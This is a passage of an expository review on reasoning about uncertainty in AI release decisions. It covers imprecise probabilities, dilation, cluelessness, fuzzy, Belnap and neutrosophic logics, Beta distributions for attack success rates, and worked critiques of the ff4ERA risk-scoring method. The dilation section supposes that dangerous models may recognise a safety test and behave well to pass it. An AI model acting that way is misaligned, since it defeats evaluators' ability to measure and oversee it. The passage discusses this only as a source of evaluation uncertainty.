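All the best packages strongly encouraged vertical automation, whatever the policy goal. Whether they should also encourage horizontal automation depended mainly on how hard new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads by itself. Many packages achieved moderate growth, but few achieved transformative growth, and only under specific technological conditions. These results are useful for identifying which uncertainties matter, but they depend on the economic model being roughly right.

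Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, applied the principles to AI disasters. They collected 28 scenarios covering loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To vary the scenarios within each class, they combined three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm. They also listed 65 things a government might need to be able to do, such as containing a deployed model. Without running simulations, team members judged whether a capability would be useful in each scenario, whether a competent government could improvise it, and whether anything could replace it. They also scored each capability's effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3.

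The team then ranked the capabilities under several decision rules. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost all of them. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of the crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed model. The team suggests that if this pattern holds, a government could start preparing before it agrees on how much risk to accept.

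The pilot is too small to establish that, since the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each. Some agreement among the rules was also built in, because every rule required a capability to be at least moderately effective. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that when scenarios are unweighted, the choice of which ones to include acts as a weighting. They mention an earlier American list in which 12 of the 15 planning scenarios concerned terrorism, so the government's list of needed capabilities was skewed toward terrorism too.

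Other work on AI recommends the approach without carrying it out. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that plans based on contested forecasts lead either to gridlock or to overconfidence. Mengesha proposes that developers, cloud companies and governments file with a public registry how they intend to respond to specified scenarios. The proposal is based partly on an experimental finding about climate policy that when players do not know where a catastrophic threshold lies, they stop contributing enough to avoid it, even if they all want to avoid it. A developer that publishes a wide range for *p* may therefore make cooperation harder, unless it also publishes what it will do across that range. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise advises US policymakers to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead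 of optimising around a point estimate.

Planners in other fields have used the method on physical systems that they can model with more confidence. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* describes how seven US states used it to find ways to make the Colorado River Basin's water supply less vulnerable. The resulting strategies combined near-term steps with guidance on how to change them as conditions unfolded. Much less data is available for modeling how people will misuse an AI system than for modeling a river.

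### Dilation, paralysis and the edges of the range

Evidence can widen a range, which statisticians call dilation. Suppose the company knows that *p* is exactly 0.08, so limited release is clearly best at *w* = 1. It then runs a test that flags half of all safe models, and the assessor thinks it could flag anywhere from 20% to 80% of dangerous ones. The rate for dangerous models is uncertain because some may fail the test while others recognise it and behave well.

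Whether or not the test flags the company's model, *p* becomes about 0.03 on the lowest assumption and 0.12 on the highest. The company has replaced an exact probability with a range that includes 0.05, the point where general and limited release are equally good. Under maximality it may now choose general release, which by its earlier estimate was worth 24 points less, so Good's theorem about free evidence does not hold here.

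Some philosophers treat dilation as a reason to reject imprecise probabilities. Others think a wider range is the right response to evidence whose meaning is unknown. The company can avoid the loss by choosing limited release before it runs the test and sticking to that choice. As with Thornley's policy for unranked options, this works only if it is reasonable to keep to an earlier plan.

A more ordinary problem is that maximality often permits every option when the range is wide, and so gives no guidance. Maximin always produces an answer, but it can be extremely cautious. If *wp* can be as high as 0.6, limited release would need more than 120 points of benefit, twice what it has, to beat delay under maximin. The possibility that the model is nearly harmless doesn't change this result.

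Small changes at the ends of the range, where an assessor is likely to have the least evidence, can also reverse the result. Under maximality, delay is ruled out if the highest *wp* is 0.29 but not if it is 0.31. Minimax regret is less sensitive at that point, but its result can change at others. If the highest admissible *p* were 0.25 instead of 0.20, with *w* still running up to 3, the largest regret from limited release would rise to 90 and the company should delay. The company should also delay if the lowest *p* were 0.05 instead of 0.02, because delay would then risk less missed benefit.

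Adding an option can also change which of the existing options minimax regret recommends. Suppose the company could delay and spend heavily on defences against misuse, which would be worth −20 points at the low end of *wp* and 40 at the high end. The largest regret from limited release rises from 60 to 100, because the company would lack those defences if the danger were high. The new option also has a largest regret of 100, while delay stays at 80. Minimax regret therefore now recommends delay over limited release, although the values of those two options have not changed.

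### Cluelessness about long-run effects

The range becomes much wider if the chooser cares about every consequence of an action, however distant. Hilary Greaves describes this problem in *Cluelessness*. Helping someone across a road may slightly change when several people meet and have children, and so change who exists for centuries. Greaves thinks we can usually ignore such effects because we have no more reason to expect good ones than bad. The hard cases are those where we have specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects. Saving children's lives, for example, may change a population's size, which could help or harm later generations in many ways that we do not know how to weigh against each other.

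Mogensen connects the problem to maximality. In the example, a donor chooses between a charity that protects people from malaria and one that grants wishes to sick children. The malaria charity does far more good in the near term, but its long-run effects are larger than its direct ones and very hard to predict. If some admissible probabilities make those effects bad enough, maximality permits the donor to choose either charity. Mogensen concludes that we lack a compelling decision theory that fully accounts for this uncertainty and still supports the usual rankings of charities.

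Anthony DiGiovanni goes further by stressing unawareness, the fact that people have not even thought of many of the possibilities that matter. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, by a critic, sets out his premises. To justify preferring one action, we must in some sense expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value. If our understanding of those consequences is too coarse, we have no grounds for that expectation. DiGiovanni thinks it is too coarse, and therefore that impartial concern for all consequences gives us no reason to choose one strategy over another.

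Other responses keep precise probabilities. *Solving the moral cluelessness problem with Bayesian joint probability distributions* (ben.smith, 2021) proposes assigning probabilities to combinations of effects. This produces an answer, but anyone who thinks the evidence supports only a range of probabilities will ask what justifies the extra precision.

In the release case, the result depends on which consequences the company counts. At *w* = 1, limited release is better than delay by 20 to 56 points. If the company also counts long-run effects worth anything from −1,000 to 1,000, the difference ranges from −980 to 1,056, and maximality no longer favours limited release. DiGiovanni's argument applies to impartial concern for all consequences and allows narrower ranges in more local decisions. A company that has to limit deaths over the next few years can therefore accept the argument and still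 have usable estimates, but it has to justify setting the distant future aside.

### Degrees of justification

Critics of DiGiovanni's argument recently objected to its reliance on maximality. In their example, an action could save a group of people from lifelong torture and at worst would prolong the torture by a nanosecond. Under maximality, if even one admissible probability gives the bad result, neither acting nor doing nothing is better. Mogensen and Thorstad have also objected that rules of this kind give a single probability function too much power to veto a choice.

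The critics propose that one option can be more justified than another to some degree. In a simple version, take the range of an option's expected value compared with doing nothing, from a lowest value *L* to a highest value *U*. If *L* is negative and *U* is positive, the degree is

*D* = (*U* + *L*) / (*U* − *L*)

The degree is 1 if the whole range is above zero and −1 if it is all below zero. This measure gives the same result as maximality where maximality gives a clear answer, but differs from it when the probabilities conflict.

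These comparisons treat delay as doing nothing. When the highest *wp* rises from 0.29 to 0.31, the degree of preference for limited release falls only from 1 to about 0.93, while under maximality the preference disappears. Small improvements also change the degree. Over the full range of *wp*, limited release is worth −60 to 56 points, which gives a degree of −0.03. Five extra points of benefit raise it to 0.05, whereas maximality leaves the options unranked in both cases. With the long-run effects included and *w* at 1, the degree is about 0.04 in favour of limited release, so the direct benefits still affect the result.

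The formula treats the midpoint of the range as special. Its defenders reply that any other point would lean towards optimism or pessimism, but they don't claim to have found the best formula. Comparing two options by the midpoints of their ranges can also give odd results. The table shows the expected values of two options under four probability functions, before and after adding the same effect to both. The effect is worth −1 under P and Q, and 1 under R and S.

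| Option | P | Q | R | S | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| A with shared effect | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B with shared effect | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A ranks above B before the common effect is added and below B afterwards, although the difference between them under each function doesn't change. Most people would expect an effect common to both options to cancel out. A defender of midpoints can answer that the effect changes how good or bad each total could be, but that answer departs substantially from the independence axiom.

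Researchers also disagree about what the set of probabilities means. If each function is one admissible way to complete an incomplete body of evidence, it is either admissible or not, and the distance from *L* to *U* has no significance of its own. Supporters of degrees think plausibility declines gradually, so a sharp line between admissible and inadmissible functions is arbitrary. DiGiovanni doubts that this resolves cluelessness about the far future, because the ends of the range may be so vague that nobody can say which is further from zero.

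Supporters suggest using the degree to decide how much to stake on an option and how hard to look for more evidence. A donor can follow this advice by dividing money among several causes. A company with one model cannot split its decision this way, and a degree of −0.03 gives it little reason to delay. It would do better to narrow the range for *p* or look for a safer way to release the model.

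## Degrees of truth and degrees of belief

A set of probabilities describes doubt about whether a model is dangerous, assuming that it either is or isn't. Many-valued logics drop that assumption and allow "the model is dangerous" to have truth values besides true and false. These values are often numbers from 0 to 1, so they are easy to mistake for probabilities, but they follow different rules and call for different responses.

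### Values between true and false

The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz published the first explicit system of many-valued logic in 1920. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic*, he doubted that statements about an open future are already true or false. Later logicians built systems for vague words, paradoxes such as "this sentence is false", and computations that never return an answer. Each system has a set of truth values and rules that give the value of a compound statement from the values of its parts.

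Stephen Kleene's logic has the values 1 for true, 0 for false and ½ for anything else. Its rules are:

- "not A" has 1 minus the value of A
- "A and B" has the lower of the two values
- "A or B" has the higher of the two values

When the only values are 0 and 1, these rules are the same as those of ordinary logic. They don't specify what ½ means. If ½ means "neither true nor false", then "A or not A" is no longer a logical law, because it has the value ½ whenever A does. Graham Priest reads ½ as "both true and false", which keeps "A or not A" a logical law, since a statement that is both true and false is still true.

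Fuzzy logics use every number from 0 to 1 as a degree of truth. They keep Kleene's "and" and "or" but usually add a stronger "and". If A has degree *x* and B has degree *y*, Łukasiewicz's rules are:

- strong "A and B": *x* + *y* − 1, or 0 if that is negative
- "if A then B": 1 − *x* + *y*, or 1 if that is higher

The strong "and" adds up how far each statement falls short of complete truth. Suppose a safety case makes ten claims, each true to degree 0.95. The whole case is true to degree 0.95 by the minimum rule, but only 0.5 by the strong rule. Another fuzzy logic multiplies the degrees, which gives about 0.60. Anyone who reports a fuzzy score therefore has to say which "and" produced it.

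The "if" rule helps with an old puzzle about vague words. If a model that doubles a novice's chance of success is dangerous, then surely one that multiplies it by 1.999 is too. After a thousand such steps, we conclude that a model that gives no help is dangerous. In Łukasiewicz's logic, the degree to which "this model is dangerous" is true can fall by 0.001 at each step, from 1 to 0. Each "if this model is dangerous, so is the next" then has the value 0.999, and the small losses add up until the conclusion has the value 0.

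Nuel Belnap's logic, which builds on work by Michael Dunn, has four values that can represent whether a computer's users have told it that a statement is true, false, both or neither. The computer counts "A and B" as true if users have told it that both parts are true, and as false if they have told it that either part is false. It counts "A or B" as true if they have told it that either part is true, and as false if they have told it that both parts are false. "Not" swaps true and false but leaves "both" and "neither" unchanged.

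Suppose one tester reports that a model failed a chemistry test and that its weights are encrypted, and another reports that the weights are not encrypted. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so a computer reasoning from these reports could infer that the model passed the chemistry test. In Belnap's logic the contradiction about encryption has no effect on the chemistry result.

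Long before this, Indian philosophers considered more options than true and false. Jain thinkers held that a claim may in some respect be true, untrue or inexpressible. These combine to give seven possibilities. The Buddhist tetralemma lists "it is", "it is not", "both" and "neither", and Nāgārjuna often rejected all four. Scholars dispute whether these are logics in the modern sense. Priest has modelled the Jain scheme with many-valued logic, but "in some respect" may only mean that a claim is true from one standpoint and false from another, which ordinary logic allows. *Navigating the Excluded Middle* (2023) finds no direct violation of the law that every claim is either true or not.

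### Vague words and unfinished tests

Suppose "the model is dangerous" has a degree of truth of 0.5. The minimum rule then gives "the model is dangerous and not dangerous" a degree of 0.5 too. If 0.5 is instead the probability that the model is dangerous, the probability that it is both dangerous and not dangerous is 0. Łukasiewicz's strong "and" also gives 0, so this example does not distinguish every fuzzy logic from probability.

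A more general difference is that no rule can calculate the probability of "A and B" from the probabilities of A and B alone. On a single toss of a fair coin, heads and tails each have a probability of 0.5. "Heads and heads" has a probability of 0.5 and "heads and tails" has a probability of 0, although both combine two probabilities of 0.5.

The French computer scientists Didier Dubois and Henri Prade wrote a paper in 2001 to clear up what they called a "long-lasting misunderstanding" about fuzzy sets and many-valued logics. They blamed it on people treating degrees of belief as degrees of truth. According to the 2010 blog post *#92. Old paper by Dubois and Prade*, the confusions persisted.

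The distinction matters when an assessor is deciding whether to keep testing. Two assessors might both assign 0.6 to "the model is dangerous". The first has not finished testing and thinks there is a 60% chance that the model is dangerous. The second has finished, knows how much the model helps novices, and thinks that this much help makes "dangerous" true to degree 0.6. Further tests could move the first assessor's number to 0 or 1, but the second would learn nothing from them.

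In the release case, the first assessor should delay, because 0.6 is above the cut-off of 0.30. A perfect test would have a 40% chance of showing that the model is safe, which would allow a general release worth 100 points, so the test is worth 40 points to the first assessor and nothing to the second.

The second assessor also can't infer the expected harm from the degree of truth alone. Suppose the degree is 0.5. If harm rises in proportion to the degree, limited release brings 100 points of harm and 60 of benefit, so the company should delay. If harm rises with the square of the degree, limited release brings only 50 points of harm and is the best option. An assessor who knows how much harm to expect can use that figure instead of the degree.

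Degrees of truth are more useful when a rule contains a vague word. A developer that follows OpenAI's framework has to decide whether a model would "significantly increase" existing routes to severe harm. It could tighten access gradually as the claim that it would becomes more true, rather than suddenly at an arbitrary point. But someone still has to assign the degree, and nobody can explain why it should be 0.6 rather than 0.61.

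Some philosophers also think the minimum rule misdescribes vagueness. If a patch of colour is on the border between red and orange, "the patch is red and it is not red" seems plainly false, not half true. Supervaluationists consider every acceptable way of making a vague word precise, and call a statement true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and neither otherwise. If a model is a borderline case, "the model is dangerous" is neither true nor false, but "the model is dangerous or it is not" is still true.

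### Bets on vague statements

An assessor who faces both a vague word and unfinished tests needs degrees of truth as well as degrees of belief. Mathematicians have worked out how to combine them by extending an argument Bruno de Finetti gave for ordinary probability.

De Finetti imagined a bookmaker who sets prices for tickets that pay $1 if a statement is true, and who will buy or sell at those prices. If the bookmaker charges 50 cents for "the model will fail the test" and 40 cents for "it will not fail", a customer can buy both for 90 cents and collect $1 whatever happens. Prices are coherent if no combination of trades guarantees the bookmaker a loss. *Three characterizations of strict coherence on infinite-valued events* (2021) states the theorem that prices on yes-or-no events are coherent exactly when they fit some probability function.

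For a vague statement, the ticket can pay out in proportion to its degree of truth. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that "the model is dangerous" will turn out to be true to degree 0.2 and that it will turn out to be completely true. The ticket will pay 20 cents or $1, so a fair price is 60 cents. In general, if *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible situations, and *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on are the statement's truth values in them, then

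credence = *c*₁*v*₁ + *c*₂*v*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*v*ₙ

A person's credence, or degree of belief, is therefore the truth value they expect on average. Paris (2001), in *A note on the Dutch Book method*, gave a general proof that covers several non-classical logics, including some in which contradictions do not imply everything. Daniele Mundici extended the theorem to Łukasiewicz's logic with infinitely many values. *Interpretation of De Finetti coherence criterion in Łukasiewicz logic* (2010) states that prices in this logic are coherent exactly when they are a weighted average of permitted assignments of truth values.

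Flaminio and Ugolini (2023), in *Encoding de Finetti's coherence within Łukasiewicz logic and MV-algebras*, study a formal system that combines degrees of truth with degrees of belief. Its basic statements can be partly true, and its other statements concern how probable the basic ones are. They show that an algorithm can decide whether a conclusion follows from given premises in this system. An assessor who adopts degrees of truth can therefore keep using credences, but they will be about statements that can be partly true.

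The assessor has to decide what the middle value means for belief. Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, asks how confident someone who knew everything would be in a statement with that value. The answer depends on how the middle value is interpreted, even when the truth tables are the same. The table applies this question to a model the assessor knows is borderline.

| Meaning of the middle value | Credence in "dangerous" | Credence in "not dangerous" | Credence in "dangerous or not dangerous" |
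|---|---|---|---|
| Neither true nor false (Kleene) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half true | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Both true and false (Priest) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither true nor false (supervaluationist) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Some philosophers reject the question. Tim Maudlin, for example, uses Kleene's tables but denies that the middle value gives any guidance about what to believe.

The supervaluationist's credences break the rule that when A and B can't both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in A and in B. Here A and B each have a credence of 0, but "A or B" has a credence of 1. *Betting on Fuzzy and Many valued Propositions* (Milne 2009) excludes such cases by requiring the values of "A and B" and "A or B" to add up to the same total as the values of A and B. Credences like the supervaluationist's are belief functions, a looser kind of measure that Glenn Shafer developed from work by Arthur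 Dempster. Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2015) devised a betting method that supports belief functions on many-valued events in *Coherence in the aggregate*. Betting arguments can therefore justify different measures, depending on how the bets work.

Someone also has to decide what a bet on a half-true statement pays. Williams points out that this payout may not match the right degree of belief. If it is reasonable to be half confident in a half-true statement but the bookmaker pays nothing for it, a person who uses that confidence to set their betting price is sure to lose money. In practice, people would have to agree on a rule for assigning degrees of truth before they could settle a bet on "the model is dangerous".

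A single credence also doesn't show whether doubt comes from vagueness or missing facts, which affects how a person should respond to new information. Williams proposes that someone who learns a statement should multiply the probability of each situation by the statement's truth value in that situation, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The table shows the effect on three assessors who accept a report that the model is dangerous.

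| What the assessor thinks beforehand | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| 60% chance completely true, 40% chance completely false | 0.6 | 1 |
| Equal chances of degree 0.2 and degree 1 | 0.6 | 0.87 |
| Certain that the degree is 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the last row, the assessor accepts the statement but still has a credence of only 0.6 in it, because they already knew exactly how dangerous the model was. This way of updating goes back to Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, and Milne defends it as the only sensible one. Williams is more cautious, because the betting argument for it assumes that a conditional bet is gradually called off as its condition becomes less true.

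Williams also adapts a version of expected utility theory to these credences, but only to show that such a theory is possible. In the release case, if harm is proportional to the degree of danger, the company can replace *p* with the expected degree and keep the cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.30.

### Lindley's challenge

The British statistician Dennis Lindley (1987) argued in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* that probability is the only satisfactory description of uncertainty. He challenged supporters of fuzzy logic and belief functions, claiming that probability could do anything their methods could do, and do it better. He later made the same case for statistics as a whole in *Philosophy of statistics*.

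Part of Lindley's case uses scoring rules, which penalise people for stating degrees of belief that turn out to be far from the truth. One common rule squares the gap between the stated number and the outcome, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. Suppose someone uses the minimum rule for uncertainty and gives 0.5 to "the model will fail the test and will not fail it". The statement is false whatever happens, so the penalty is always 0.25, but it would have been 0 if the person had answered 0.

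This is a strong argument against using fuzzy values to measure uncertainty about yes-or-no events. It has less force against degrees of truth, because it assumes that every statement is either true or false. If a statement is half true, the best answer is 0.5. Williams shows that when statements can be partly true, the scoring argument supports the same expected truth values as the betting argument.

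Zadeh took the opposite side in *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI*, arguing that probability theory lacks the vocabulary for vague events and vague probabilities. A follower of Lindley could answer that "dangerous to degree 0.6" means that 60% of competent speakers would call the model dangerous. The number would then have a clear meaning, and a survey could measure it. But the survey would measure how people use the word, and two people who knew the result could still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

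Dubois and Prade object that uncertainty has several sources. In a set of slides, Dubois lists randomness, missing information and conflicting information, and says no single approach, such as probability, can account for all of them. He recommends probability for randomness, sets and intervals for missing information, and, for conflicting information, methods that merge sources or weigh arguments. Berenji makes a different distinction in *Responses to "An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty"*. He assigns vague words such as "young" to many-valued logic, and unspecific words such as "teenager", which covers ages 13 to 19, to probability and related theories.

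Dubois and Prade can accept Lindley's argument when it concerns a repeatable random event with a clear outcome. They disagree with him about whether probability can also represent the state of the evidence.

### Missing and conflicting evidence

A probability of 0.5 can come from a complete lack of evidence or from strong evidence on both sides, and readers can't tell which from the number alone. Belnap's logic gives the two cases different values, "neither" and "both".

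*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models by asking a model to verify a statement and, separately, to refute it. The model could do neither for "America was discovered in 1492", because the answer depends on whether one counts indigenous peoples and Norse explorers. On two sets of factual questions, the method scored about 6 percentage points higher than asking for a single verdict. It abstained when the replies conflicted or were uncertain, so some of the gain may come from skipping hard cases.

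They also tested the approach on 228 statements about medicines and 712 more that a program inferred from them. The approach found 92 contradictions that corresponded to medically significant errors, such as the inference that opioids are not addictive. The contradictions did not spread to the other statements. Here "both" means that the evidence within one system conflicts, which is a reason to check an entry before anyone relies on it.

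Belnap's values don't show how strong the evidence is. An anonymous post and a large trial count equally, so a well-supported claim becomes "both" as soon as one person denies it. An assessor who entered the two biology studies from February 2026 as reports for and against the danger would also get "both", even though the studies' results are compatible. Neutrosophic logic uses a similar scheme but gives each claim separate numerical degrees of truth, falsity and indeterminacy.

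Bayesians, who represent all uncertainty with probabilities, can describe the evidence by using a whole distribution in place of one number. Suppose a company wants to know how often an attack gets past its model's safety filter. A common choice for an unknown rate *x* is the Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), which gives each rate a weight proportional to

*x*<sup>*a*−1</sup>(1 − *x*)<sup>*b*−1</sup>

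A Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution over an attack's success rate has an average of *a*/(*a* + *b*). Beta(1,1) treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each test adds 1 to *a* if the attack succeeds or to *b* if a filter blocks it, so starting from Beta(1,1), 49 successes and 49 blocks give Beta(50,50). Both distributions average 0.5, but Beta(50,50) is much narrower.

This spread shows how much evidence there is, but it can hide conflicts in that evidence. Suppose one team ran 49 attacks that all succeeded, and another ran 49 that all failed. If the company pools the results, it gets the same Beta(50,50) it would get if both teams had seen mixed results with the same totals. It could instead assume that only one team's tests are valid and give each team a one-half probability of being the valid one. The table compares the results of the two approaches.

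| Evidence | Distribution | Average | Standard deviation | Average after one more successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | Beta(1,1) | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 98 tests, pooled | Beta(50,50) | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.505 |
| Two teams, only one valid | equal mix of Beta(50,1) and Beta(1,50) | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.96 |

The charge that probability hides the state of the evidence therefore holds for a single number but not for a suitable distribution. However, the company can see the conflict in the last row only because it kept the teams' results separate and allowed for one of them to be wrong. It also had to choose a starting distribution. Beta(1,1) is flat for the rate of success per attack but not for the chance that at least one of two attacks succeeds, so it does not represent pure ignorance.

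If harm is proportional to the rate of successful attacks, expected utility depends only on the average rate, and the company should make the same immediate decision in all three cases. Another valid test result would barely move the pooled estimate but would nearly settle which team was right, so the value of further testing differs greatly between the cases. Neither Belnap's "both" nor the mixed distribution explains why the teams disagree. The company might find out why by comparing the attacks the teams used, before it pays for more tests.

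## Fuzzy and neutrosophic methods proposed for AI risk

Some researchers have developed complete methods for assessing AI that use degrees of truth. Fuzzy methods turn vague ratings such as "high" into a risk score. Neutrosophic methods use separate numbers for how true and how false a claim is, so that strong reasons on both sides stay visible.

### A fuzzy risk score

Dyoub and Lisi, in *Towards Ethical Risk Assessment of Symbiotic AI Systems with Fuzzy Rules*, proposed fuzzy rules for judging the ethical risks of AI systems that work closely with people, such as healthcare assistants. *ff4ERA* (2025) extends those rules into a method with six steps:

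1. List the ethical risks and the factors that affect each one.
2. Use fuzzy rules to calculate the level of each risk, from 0 to 100.
3. Ask experts how much they trust each input and rule, and combine the answers into a certainty factor from 0 to 1.
4. Ask experts how important each risk is compared with the others, and convert the answers into weights.
5. Multiply the level, the certainty factor and the weight to get an Ethical Risk Score for each risk.
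6. Vary the inputs to see how the scores respond.

In the worked example, a care robot's patient refuses her medicine. The robot can try again or accept her decision, and the risks are physical harm, a violation of her autonomy and a loss of trust.

Four ratings from 1 to 10 determine the level of physical harm: the severity of her condition (8), her mental state (6), her blood pressure (7) and her temperature (9). The degree to which severity is "high" rises linearly from 0 at a rating of 5 to 1 at a rating of 10, so a rating of 8 is high to degree (8 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.6. For blood pressure and temperature, the line starts at 6, so their ratings of 7 and 9 are high to degrees 0.25 and 0.75.

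Under one rule, physical harm is high if severity, blood pressure or temperature is high. For "or", the method takes the highest of the three degrees, so this rule applies to degree 0.75. A rule for medium harm applies to degree 0.15. Each conclusion has its own curve on the scale from 0 to 100. The method cuts each curve off at the degree to which its rule applies, combines the cut curves, and takes the centre of the area underneath, which is 78.

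The experts' confidence is 0.62 that severity is high, 0.34 that blood pressure is high and 0.79 that temperature is high. Their confidence in the rule is 0.8. To get the certainty factor, the method multiplies the highest of the first three values by the confidence in the rule, which gives 0.79 × 0.8 = 0.632.

The weights come from the fuzzy analytic hierarchy process, in which experts compare the risks in pairs. Here one hypothetical expert judges physical harm moderately more important than autonomy and strongly more important than trust, and autonomy moderately more important than trust. "Moderately" means about 3 times as important (range 2 to 4), and "strongly" means about 5 times (range 4 to 6). For each risk, the method multiplies its three comparisons (counting 1 for the comparison with itself), takes the cube root, and rescales the results so the weights add up to 1.

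| Risk | Level | Certainty factor | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 78 | 0.632 | 0.573 | 28.25 |
| Violation of autonomy | 25 | 0.648 | 0.282 | 4.57 |
| Loss of trust | 65 | 0.525 | 0.145 | 4.95 |

The score for physical harm is therefore 0.573 × 0.632 × 78 = 28.25, which makes it the robot's first priority. Anyone who disagrees can trace the score back to a particular rule or judgement. In *ff4ERA*, decisions are meant to follow from risk thresholds, but the example does not set any, so the scores do not determine an action. *fEDM+* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2026) is a related framework that joins the fuzzy risk module to rules for making ethical decisions.

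The published calculation contains mistakes. With the middle values, 3 and 5, the three cube roots are 2.47, 1 and 0.41, which give weights of about 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10. Physical harm still ranks first with these weights, at about 31, but autonomy (4.2) moves ahead of trust (3.6). *ff4ERA* also reports that the expert's comparisons fail a standard consistency test, with a ratio of 0.69 against a limit of 0.10, and uses them anyway. The correct ratio is about 0.03, which passes.

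### How the score treats ignorance

The certainty factor is a more serious problem, because it lowers the score as the experts become less sure. If they had no confidence in the rule for physical harm, the score would be 0 however ill the patient was. Developers such as Anthropic have instead applied stricter safeguards when they were unsure about a model.

The method scores only risks, but suppose the company in the release case discounted expected harm in the same way. At *p* = 0.08, general release has 80 points of expected harm and limited release has 16. A certainty factor of 0.5 reduces these to 40 and 8, which raises the value of general release from 20 points to 60 and that of limited release from 44 to 52. Any certainty factor below 0.625 makes general release look better, so the company could justify a riskier launch by doing less research. The discount also counts doubt twice,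 since *p* already reflects how unsure the company is.

The discount works backwards for autonomy. The certainty factor of 0.648 is the experts' confidence in a rule that concludes the violation of autonomy is *low*, so the risk score would rise if they became more confident in that rule.

The weights have the same weakness as direct ratings of importance, because the expert compares harm, autonomy and trust without considering how much of each is at stake.

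### What the sensitivity tests found

One of the five properties that *ff4ERA* requires of a sound method is that a small rise in any input should raise the score. In tests that varied one input at a time, the score rose with blood pressure and temperature, and mental state had little effect. But as severity rose from low to medium, the score for physical harm fell before rising again. The rule for medium harm starts to apply in this range and pulls the average down, even though the patient's high temperature hasn't changed. *ff4ERA* describes the dip as an expected result of overlapping curves and suggests ways to remove it, but still concludes that the method has the required property.

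Another test altered the expert's comparisons at random 500 times, and physical harm kept the highest score. Autonomy scores above trust in all five samples printed in full, as it does in the corrected calculation.

The last test varied six quantities at once in 6,144 runs and measured how much of the variation in the physical-harm score came from each. In the published table, the certainty factor accounts for about 25% on its own and the weight for about 16%, compared with at most 12% for any measurement of the patient. The paper's text gives different figures and ranks the weight first. In both versions, the experts' numbers each account for more of the variation on their own than any single patient measurement.

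These tests show how the formula responds to its inputs, but not whether the scores are right, because the study does not compare them with the judgement of doctors or nurses, patient outcomes, or scores from any other method. It contrasts the approach with reinforcement learning only in words, and leaves user studies for later.

### Separate degrees of truth and falsity

The mathematician Florentin Smarandache introduced neutrosophic logic in 1998. It gives a claim three numbers from 0 to 1: its degrees of truth (*T*), indeterminacy (*I*) and falsity (*F*). Their sum can be anything from 0 to 3. If there are strong reasons both for and against releasing a model, "we should release it" might get (0.8, 0.1, 0.7). If nobody knows anything relevant, it might get (0, 1, 0).

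Smarandache and Leyva-Vázquez (2026) argue in *(T, I, N, F) Neutrosophic Weak and Strong Paraconsistency* that the usual methods hide conflict. A single probability cannot show it, and a set of probabilities widens both when evidence conflicts and when it is scarce. They acknowledge that some existing methods can represent conflict, such as the transferable belief model (a variant of belief functions) and a probability distribution that keeps its sources separate, as in the example of the two testing teams. Their criticism therefore applies most strongly to methods that reduce everything to one number early.

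*T* (truth) and *F* (falsity) cannot both be degrees of belief in the ordinary sense, because they can add up to more than 1. For example, an assessor could give "the model is dangerous" a *T* of 0.8 and an *F* of 0.7. These numbers could instead measure how much support each side has, but an assessor weighing a possible disaster also needs to know how likely the disaster is.

Smarandache and Leyva-Vázquez treat *T* + *F* above 1 as a sign of real value conflict. They distinguish this from cases where the total exceeds 1 only when *I* is added, which may reflect mere ignorance. But they define *T* and *F* as degrees of supporting and contradicting evidence, and evidence can conflict even when values don't. For example, two sound laboratory trials with opposite results could push *T* + *F* above 1.

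To detect conflict within a group of ethical principles, the method takes the highest *T*, the average *I* and the highest *F* among them. This can flag trivial disagreements. If one principle fully supports an option (*T* = 1, *F* = 0) and another slightly opposes it (*F* = 0.05), the highest *T* and *F* add up to 1.05, which counts as conflict. If one principle gives the highest *T*, 0.5, and another gives the highest *F*, also 0.5, the sum is exactly 1, which does not count. Adding principles can raise the highest *T* and *F* but never lower them, so with a long enough list the method will find conflict almost everywhere.

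### A decision rule for divided communities

With three colleagues, Smarandache and Leyva-Vázquez also proposed a rule for choosing when communities disagree. Each community *i* gives an action *a* its own *T*, *I* and *F*, and a coefficient Ω of 0 or more expresses how much that community dislikes indeterminacy. The score of the action is

*σ*(*a*) = the lowest value, across communities, of *T*ᵢ − *F*ᵢ − Ωᵢ*I*ᵢ

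and the action is admissible if *σ*(*a*) is at least 0. Suppose two communities rate the options in the release case as follows, with Ω = 1 for both.

| Option | First community (*T*, *I*, *F*) | Its value | Second community (*T*, *I*, *F*) | Its value | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | (0.8, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.4 | (0.4, 0.3, 0.7) | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Limited release | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.2 | (0.6, 0.3, 0.3) | 0 | 0 |

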